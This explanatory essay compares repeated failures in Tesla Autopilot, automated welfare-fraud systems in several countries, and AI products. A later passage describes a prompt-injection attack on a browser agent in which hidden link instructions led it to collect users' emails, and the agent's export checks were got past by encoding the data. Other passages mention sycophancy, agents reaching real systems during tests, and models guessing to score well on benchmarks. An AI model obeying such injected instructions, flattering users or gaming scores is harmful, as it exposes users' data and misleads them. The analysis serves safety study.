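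These changes show that Tesla responded to the failures. Drivers also bear some responsibility, and the NTSB named their inattention as a cause of both the Williston and Culver City crashes. But a company can foresee that many drivers will stop watching the road, and NHTSA holds that foreseeable misuse does not rule out a defect in the car.

Tesla's safety comparison between driving with and without Autopilot is weaker than it sounds. Its reports give the miles driven per crash for each, but leave out where most of the driving takes place, according to the news site techyes. This matters because people mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

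For example, suppose that cars crash once every four million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways but only 30% of other miles are, drivers using Autopilot will average 3.1 million miles per crash and other drivers 1.3 million. Autopilot will look more than twice as safe even though it makes no difference.

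Tesla's count of crashes is also incomplete. The company mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys, but airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Tesla can miss even severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna. These gaps make it misleading to compare Tesla's figures with national statistics on all police-reported crashes. They would not distort a comparison of Teslas driven with and without Autopilot if they were equally common in both groups.

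Research on other makes gives little support to the claim that partial automation prevents crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars that had only features such as automatic braking. The study did not include Teslas, so Autopilot could still be better. But a system that is safer on average can still have one kind of crash that its maker could prevent.

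### Did the failure rate rise?

Of the 16 crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles, one happened in 2018, two in 2019, four in 2020, eight in 2021 and one in January 2022. The count doubled every year through 2021, but the number of Teslas was growing almost as fast. NHTSA's inquiry after the 2016 Williston crash covered 43,781 cars, and the one it opened in August 2021 covered about 765,000, an average growth of about 75% a year.

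A growing fleet could explain most of the increase in crashes, although the number of cars is only a rough guide to miles driven on Autopilot and the two inquiries covered different models. With so few crashes, the rise from four in 2020 to eight in 2021 could also easily be chance. Even if Autopilot mileage had stayed the same, the 95% interval for the rate ratio between the two years would run from 0.6 to 6.6.

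Crash detection also improved after June 2021, when NHTSA ordered carmakers to report crashes in which a partly automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers crashes that kill someone or send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, require a vehicle to be towed, or involve a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. NHTSA's review used these reports for its second period, when the monthly number of relevant crashes was almost four times as high as in the first. Much of that increase probably came from the new reports.

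Carmakers originally had one day to report the most serious of these crashes and five days to report the rest. Since June 16, 2025, they have had five days for all. The change should delay some reports without affecting the eventual total, so it matters less for crash counts over many years than the order's introduction in 2021.

Reports filed under the order are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a carmaker can only report crashes it knows about. Ford submitted just 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and at least 16 of them came from drivers or their representatives. It learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB asked about it a month later. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla probably detects a larger share of its crashes than Ford does. NHTSA took this into account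 and based its criticism of Autopilot on how the crashes happened rather than the number of reports.

The number of miles driven with these systems on is still missing. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report it, but the 2021 order covers only crashes. In May 2024, as part of its inquiry into the recall, NHTSA asked Tesla for its mileage with and without Autopilot for every month since January 2021, and for every week since the recall, split between cars with and without the remedy. With those figures, NHTSA could test whether the crash rate fell, but outsiders may not be able to check the result because companies often ask NHTSA to keep such data confidential, as Tesla did with its entire response in 2021.

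## Why have automated welfare fraud systems failed in one country after another?

Since 2013, automated checks in the United States, Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have led officials to accuse innocent benefit claimants of fraud, demand money they did not owe or stop their payments. If governments learn from one another, the later systems should have avoided the earlier ones' mistakes. But the systems did not all work the same way. Some applied fixed rules or matched one set of records against another. Others used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and gives each new person a risk score.

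### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment insurance claims, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

That figure appears to come from a review of just over 20,000 cases that the computer had decided by itself, and it does not apply to every case. A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. If both rates held throughout, about 32,000 of the 48,000 findings were wrong. The staff may have caught some of the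 computer's errors, but they were a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the accusations reviewed were still wrong. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015.

Many of the errors came from averaging a person's wages over a quarter, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversals in the second review. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it seem that the person earned $500 a week while unemployed, so an honest claim looks like fraud.

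Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake over longer periods. It took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and demanded repayment if the result did not match what they had reported while on benefits. This method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and people with irregular work are more likely to need benefits for part of the year.

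Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some people could not answer the government's letters because of disability or distress. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the government passed some debts to private collectors, who had incentives to mention the penalties for not paying.

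In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later made 57 recommendations and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

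Australia could not have learned from Michigan's reviews before launching Robodebt, because Michigan published the 93% figure about 17 months after the launch. By then Australians were already criticising the same method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government persisted with the scheme for almost three years after heavy public criticism in 2016. Numerous tribunal decisions also rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. The government therefore had good evidence of the fault and could have stopped using averages at any time. This is strong evidence that it failed to learn from Australia's own experience.

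### The Dutch childcare scandal and SyRI

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for childcare benefits fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

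The Dutch government used another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court ordered the government to stop using the system.

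The childcare scandal and the SyRI judgment show different failures, although people often mention them together. The scandal was about false accusations, while the judgment was about whether the law protected people's privacy. The judgment therefore does not establish how often SyRI was wrong, since even a system that makes few mistakes can intrude too far into people's lives.

### Scores that nobody tested for bias

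Dutch cities had their own systems. Rotterdam's algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers from migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists that has examined welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries, found in 2023 that Rotterdam's algorithm was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city suspended use of the algorithm.

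Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that CNAF, the French social security agency that pays family benefits, confirmed it had never audited its own model for bias. Campaigners have taken CNAF to court, claiming that its algorithm discriminates against people with low incomes and disabilities. CNAF's admission does not prove their claim, but an agency that has never checked for bias cannot confidently say that its system is fair.

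Failing to run such a test is much less excusable than failing to remove every bias. A basic test only compares how often the system wrongly flags people in different groups. To run one, the agency must know which group people belong to and investigate enough cases to find out who was innocent. By 2020 the childcare scandal had given every Dutch authority a reason to run one.

In September 2023, after the Dutch privacy regulator raised a concern, a Rotterdam councillor asked whether the city was working on a new version of the algorithm despite its earlier promises and, if so, whether it did not want to learn from its mistakes. The City of Rotterdam (2023) replied that it was not working on one, and that it was not the city's place to interpret the signals the regulator had received.

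### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam had also once used a crude system, called the Fraud Scorecard, that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to replace caseworkers' first look at welfare applications and select which ones to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. They also projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

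Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, told journalists, "We've learned from the things that happened before us." Smart Check's design supports his claim. The system used a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers also tried to avoid characteristics that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

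The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the public register of Dutch government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also received training on the danger of trusting the model too much. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted outside experts and gave Lighthouse several versions of the model to examine.

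A council of welfare recipients and their advocates still opposed the project, arguing that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. If a system flagged 90% of fraudulent applications and 10% of honest ones, then among 10,000 applications it would flag 270 of the 300 fraudulent ones and 970 of the 9,700 honest ones. Nearly four out of five flagged people would be innocent, even though the system would classify 90% of applications correctly. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so its figures would be different, but the same problem affects any search for something rare.

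The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse obtained the results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

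The model was biased against foreigners by the second measure, but against Dutch citizens by the third, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot be fair by every such measure at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations equally, which seems reasonable given how stressful they can be.

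The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. To correct the model, the city changed the weight of past cases in training, for example by giving less weight to cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, although Lighthouse found that it made the model less fair to full-time parents.

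In 2023 Amsterdam used the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model produced extra flags partly because more than half of the cases used to train it had been labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. As a result, it greatly overestimated how many problems there would be. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but found the new bias harder to explain.

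Some of that bias could have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 95% interval for the ratio of women's to men's wrongful flag rates would run from 0.98 to 1.52, which just includes 1, or no difference. If it wrongly flagged 25% of the men, chance would be a less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, and a larger sample would have helped settle the question. But each month of testing would have exposed real applicants to a system that might discriminate against them.

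Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam did more to learn from past failures than any other authority discussed here. It studied what had gone wrong before, designed a remedy, tested it and stopped when the results were bad. Critics such as Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, think it drew the wrong lesson. In his view, the earlier scandals should have taught officials not to judge people by predictions from past data at all. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, criticizes the city for returning to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased, and for not yet publishing the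 report it promised on human bias.

### British parents and their missing return flights

The United Kingdom's most recent failure involved a system that matched records without machine learning. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some do not report the move. HMRC therefore arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline data and identify people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

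The data recorded what passengers told airlines before a trip, so it could include people who never boarded. It also missed some returns. A parent who flew out of Northern Ireland, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the border would seem to have left for good.

HMRC knew that the data could not establish where someone lived. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that the parent was still employed in Britain. If they found none, HMRC suspended the benefit and asked the parent for evidence. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it no longer had enough experienced staff and used temporary workers instead. They could not do the employment check reliably, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process, after payments had already stopped. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the results:

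| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not entitled to the benefit | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Entitled, after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Not yet decided by April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC suspended payments to more than 14,000 families who were either entitled to them or cleared by the employment check. Parents travelling to most European countries received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, and some had to find bank statements or medical records. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* quotes a critic who said families had been "forced to prove their innocence".

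The missing employment check explains only part of this. Even with the check, the pilot had stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them. At the same rate, a rollout of 23,794 matches would have stopped payments to about 8,000 entitled families. HMRC had the pilot's results before it expanded the scheme, but it regarded the pilot as a success because 61% of its enquiries found someone who was not entitled, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It also expected a return of £14 for every £1 spent. Neither measure included the harm to families whose payments HMRC stopped by mistake.

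The scheme did find thousands of people who were not entitled to the benefit, and HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million. HMRC also reacted much faster than Australia had. Within two to four weeks of problems becoming obvious in mid-October 2025, it had stopped opening new enquiries, restored a simpler employment check and let parents confirm their entitlement by telephone. It points out that there have been few complaints and that it has paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so the small sum is weak evidence that the harm was small.

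When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it began with 50 new cases a week. Parents now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. HMRC has also restored the employment check to the start of the process, added ferry and rail data, and removed Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. The longer period to reply is probably the most important change, because it protects people the checks miss.

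### Which failure do the systems share?

All of these systems drew conclusions from facts that did not support them. Average earnings are a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular week, and a missing return flight does not prove that someone emigrated. Smart Check relied on the assumption that new applicants who resembled people in past investigations also needed investigating. But some wrong inferences are unavoidable, and people make them too. When caseworkers in Amsterdam chose which applicants to investigate, more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing.

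Pressure to recover money does not distinguish the worst cases from the others either. HMRC and Amsterdam both expected large savings, but Amsterdam stopped anyway. Governments also have a legitimate reason to look for incorrect payments. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25.

How the authorities acted on a wrong inference matters more. Michigan let a computer make findings of fraud, Australia treated an average as proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise, and HMRC stopped payments before hearing from the parents. In Amsterdam, a flag led to three stages of human review. The flag alone did not put anyone in debt, though an investigation could still be distressing and delay a payment.

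Human review helps only if the reviewer has the time, skill and evidence to disagree with the computer. Michigan's staff were involved in thousands of wrong findings, and HMRC gave the work to people who could not do the most useful check. Requiring officials to confirm actual earnings or residence before raising a debt or stopping a payment would have prevented most of the wrongful decisions in Michigan, Australia and Britain. Those three cases are therefore the same failure under the strict test, which groups incidents that one measure would prevent.

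The same rule would not fix a biased risk score, because an investigation can harm someone even if the official clears them. Rotterdam's system needed a test for bias, and France's still does. Biased scores are a second type of failure, and a government can learn to avoid one type while repeating the other.

In 2020, South Africa introduced automated checks on who could receive a new grant for people in distress. The High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The checks determined eligibility rather than detecting fraud, so the case is a recurrence only if the failure is defined more broadly, for example as automated systems wrongly denying people benefits.

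### Did governments know about one another's failures?

The best evidence of learning between authorities comes from within single countries. Amsterdam's officials said earlier scandals had shaped Smart Check, and Trouw, a Dutch newspaper that investigated the project, describes an effort to avoid repeating earlier Dutch disasters. HMRC has shared what it learned with the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other British benefits, and with the government's anti-fraud authority.

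There is less evidence that countries learned from one another. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, submitted an opinion to the Dutch court in the SyRI case, according to ASIL, a society of international lawyers. Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* reports that he later called the judgment a strong precedent for other courts. This shows that the ruling received attention abroad, but not that a ministry in another country changed any system because of it.

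HMRC could easily have known about Robodebt, because the Royal Commission had published its report, in English, two years before the Child Benefit rollout. The scheme's designers may not have read it. But as in Australia, officials also had evidence of the problem at home. HMRC's own pilot was a more direct warning, since it had already shown that about four in ten of the families whose payments it stopped were entitled to them.

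Even officials who look abroad may find an incomplete account. Amsterdam's register entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but still says the model is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and treats groups more equally. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second, yet the entry omits the pilot's results. Officials who relied on the register might conclude that Smart Check was well designed and that Amsterdam stopped using it for reasons unrelated to its design.

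The DWP may soon provide a better test of whether these lessons spread. In October 2026 it told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, a benefit for people out of work or on low incomes. Both can be true, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not necessarily a fraud investigation. The DWP says staff will make all the decisions. To show that it has learned from HMRC and Amsterdam, it would need to keep paying people during a review and publish how often the model wrongly selects people from different groups.

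## Do repeated failures show failed learning or unsolved technical problems?

Some companies have a reasonable excuse for repeated failures because nobody knows how to fix the problem completely. OpenAI and Britain's NCSC, for example, think prompt injection may never be fully solved. Critics reply that a company that knows this should be careful about giving an AI agent access to a customer's email. The two sides often agree on the facts but disagree about what the company should have learned from them.

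### Two arguments about the same repeat

The no-remedy argument runs as follows:

1. A repeat shows a failure to learn only if the learner could have prevented it.
2. Nobody has a remedy for this failure.
3. The repeat therefore shows only that the problem is hard.

The release argument accepts that the problem is hard but reaches a different conclusion:

1. After the first publicized incident, the company knows that the failure can happen and that it cannot fix the cause.
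2. It can still decide what to release, to whom and with what checks.
3. If it releases the product as though the problem were solved, and the failure recurs, it has ignored what it knew.

The argument that failures recur because no remedy exists is weakest where it overlooks partial remedies. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, agrees with the NCSC that nobody can yet block prompt injections as a class. He describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in which a web link contained hidden instructions to collect the user's emails and calendar entries. Comet had checks against sending out private data, but the attack got past them by encoding the data first. Perplexity could not have made its model immune to every such link, but it could have made the checks look for encoded data or required the user's approval before a link could access the inbox.

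The best reply to the release argument is that waiting also has drawbacks. Suppose an assistant saves a million people an hour each per month and leaks one person's email per month. Waiting a year for a fix would prevent 12 leaks but deprive users of 12 million hours of saved time, and many users would rather take the risk. Waiting can also delay the discovery of problems that testing misses. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. Customers of a company that waits may also switch to a less careful competitor.

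These replies are most convincing when the people who take the risk are the ones who benefit. The women in Grok's sexualized images and the firefighters parked ahead of a Tesla never chose to use the product. Companies can also keep some of the benefits without a full release, for example by running a small pilot or offering an agent without access to the user's accounts.

Companies often compromise by releasing the product and having a person approve what it does. But The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, thinks such oversight fails quickly. If he is right, human approval is not the remedy companies thought it was, and they can't cite a human reviewer to justify a risky release, as Tesla cited its drivers.

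### Which part of hallucination is a technical limit?

Hallucination is a good test of the two arguments because researchers have worked out which part of it is unavoidable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues traced the problem through two stages of training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that does this well will generally produce some falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. Their proof links writing to judging. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also act as a judge, by accepting statements it finds likely and rejecting the rest. If the judge sees an equal mix of true statements and random errors, then:

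error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − two corrections

One correction is small when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the text it learned from, as they usually do after this stage.

A model can easily judge whether an answer is right when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often this will happen. The share of items that appear only once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of later questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen, and it should get at least that share wrong.

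This technical limit applies only to the first stage of training. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and the second stage could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think the second stage often fails to do this because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

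OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it is wrong almost three times as often. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

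Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, because at 75% it would break even on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested a simple remedy on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered every question twice and gave no answer if its two attempts disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models also lost some right answers. A developer that wants to lead an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason not to use the remedy, even though it reduces errors.

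Benchmark writers choose how to score answers, but OpenAI and its rivals also choose what to reward in training. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank a wrong answer below no answer. Blaming the benchmarks spreads responsibility across the whole field, which benefits OpenAI even though it could change its own training first.

The technical limit may not explain invented references, the most famous kind of hallucination. Other works usually mention a publication many times, so the proof gives no reason to expect many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database. If so, the remedy is to look up each reference in a database. The same probably applies to well-known court decisions, though less to obscure ones.

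*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this account, arguing that a model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so better scoring cannot teach it when not to answer. That seems too strong, because *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Still, models judge their own certainty badly. When Kalai and colleagues set penalties equivalent to three or nine points per error, all four models answered so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

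Differences between companies also suggest that hallucination rates depend partly on the companies' choices. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for academic references and checked them against three databases. The hallucination rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little too high, because about a tenth of a sample of the "hallucinated" references were real. GPT-5-mini's rate may also have fallen partly because it gave fewer references, less than half as many as GPT-4o-mini. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, so users can avoid some hallucinations by comparing several models' answers.

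### Getting used to a known risk

A company that releases a flawed product and sees no disaster may begin to treat the flaw as harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually accept a practice that breaks their own safety standards because nothing bad has happened yet.

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had noted erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets on 14 of the previous 24 missions (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*). Managers came to expect the erosion and stopped treating it as a reason to delay a flight. On the next mission the seals failed and all seven astronauts died. The earlier flights were weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight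 had a one-in-ten risk of disaster, there would be an 8% chance of completing 24 in a row safely.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes a December 2025 essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions and then relax human oversight because "it worked last time." In his view, they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines. Browser agents fit this description well, since researchers have demonstrated many attacks on them but almost no victims are known.

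*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI developers in general and identifies four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from earlier successes, safety information that does not reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight.

One objection is that deviance requires a standard. Paradies (2016) points out in *Normalization of Deviation Does Not Exist* that to deviate is to leave a set path, which in a company is usually set by management. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, Schneier (2016) describes a 2014 Gulfstream crash in which the pilots had checklists and ignored them. AI companies have no equally settled checklist for when an agent may read someone's email, but outsiders can use the companies' public promises as the standard, such as OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy.

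The research supporting the concept is also limited. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies from high-risk industries and found that most were conceptual or relied on accident reports and case studies. Such studies mostly leave out organisations that relaxed an unnecessary rule and came to no harm.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA was, and that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. They also acknowledge that revised safety policies, resignations of safety researchers and similar evidence could mean that a company is growing careless or that it is learning. To tell the difference, they suggest checking what prompts a company to change its policies. It is probably learning if the changes follow new safety information, and probably normalizing the risk if they follow a competitor's moves. By this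 test, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results would count as learning, but one decision doesn't establish a pattern, and Barkett and colleagues leave the systematic comparison to future research.

### Four tests

The no-remedy argument and the release argument can each be right about different failures. Four questions help to decide between them:

1. Did anyone know a working remedy? A check or a restriction counts if it would prevent much of the harm, even if the cause remained.
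2. Did those responsible adopt it?
3. Did the failure rate fall?
4. Did exposure grow while the problem stayed open?

The best evidence that a company failed to learn is that it did not adopt a known remedy. If nobody knew a remedy, the growth in exposure to the failure matters more, because it shows how the company acted when it knew the problem was unsolved.

| Series | Working remedy known? | Adopted? | Failure rate fell? | Exposure grew? |
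|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal citations | Yes, looking up each case | By some lawyers | Unknown for filings; newer models invent fewer than GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| Invented scientific references | Yes, looking up each work | Not widely enough | No, it rose until at least August 2025 | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Partly, through training and instructions | By some developers | In some models, with no clear overall fall | Yes |
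| Jailbreaks | Partly, through stronger safeguards | Unevenly | In the best-defended systems | Probably |
| Prompt injection in browsers | Partly, by limiting what agents can do | Partly | In Anthropic's tests; otherwise unknown | Yes |
| Grok's sexualized images | Yes, stronger safeguards before launch | Late and incompletely | Unknown | Yes |
| Agents reaching real systems during tests | Yes for most cases, closed connections and live monitoring | After the incidents | Unknown | Unknown |
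| Teslas hitting emergency vehicles | Partly, through stricter checks on drivers | Late | Unknown | Yes |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Yes, a pause at school times | Not by January 2026, though Waymo changed its software | Unknown | Unknown |
| Welfare decisions based on averages or missing flights | Yes, confirming the facts before acting | Mostly after the harm | Unknown | Yes, in Britain |

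Every series of failures has at least a partial remedy, so none can be fully excused on the grounds that no remedy exists. But some remedies require much greater sacrifices than others. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while the strictest limits on a browser agent make it much less useful. Declining an easy remedy is hard to defend. When a remedy would remove most of a product's usefulness, reasonable people can disagree about whether to release the product, and a repeated failure does not settle that disagreement.

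Invented legal citations are the clearest case of a known remedy that did not reach everyone. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that they persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The legal profession's response relied on each lawyer to remember and apply the lesson.

A company that expands a product is not necessarily reckless, because a falling failure rate can outweigh the growing exposure. But if the company doesn't measure its failure rate, neither it nor outsiders can know whether this is happening. Some of the unknowns in the table reflect missing research, but others are figures that companies could publish. For example, Tesla could publish its mileage data, and X could publish the baseline for its claim that violations fell by half.

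### Failures that did not come back

All the series in the table recurred, so they cannot show what happens when a remedy works. Some other well-known failures stopped, at least at the company responsible.

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 *Wired* found that the app did not identify gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and *The New York Times* found the same for gorillas in 2023. Because Google had withdrawn this small part of the feature, outsiders could not tell whether the underlying program would still make the mistake.

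Google's remedy caused little inconvenience, because few people need to search their photos for gorillas, but it protected only Google's users. The failure did not return at Google, but it recurred at Facebook in 2021, when the company asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. Facebook apologised and switched that feature off too.

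Uber tried to fix its self-driving programme after a fatal crash, then gave it up. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's system had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests, changed the software and how it supervised its drivers, and resumed on a small scale that December. Two years later it agreed to sell the programme to Aurora, another self-driving company. Uber's test cars did not kill anyone else, but they drove too little after the crash to show that the changes had worked.

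Chatbots were once notorious for miscounting the letters in a word, a less serious failure that provides a better example of repair. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time. Language models process text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters, which makes counting difficult. DeepSeek's R1 model avoids this problem by spelling out the word before it counts, and it reliably finds the one D, so DeepSeek did not have to stop its chatbot from answering the question.
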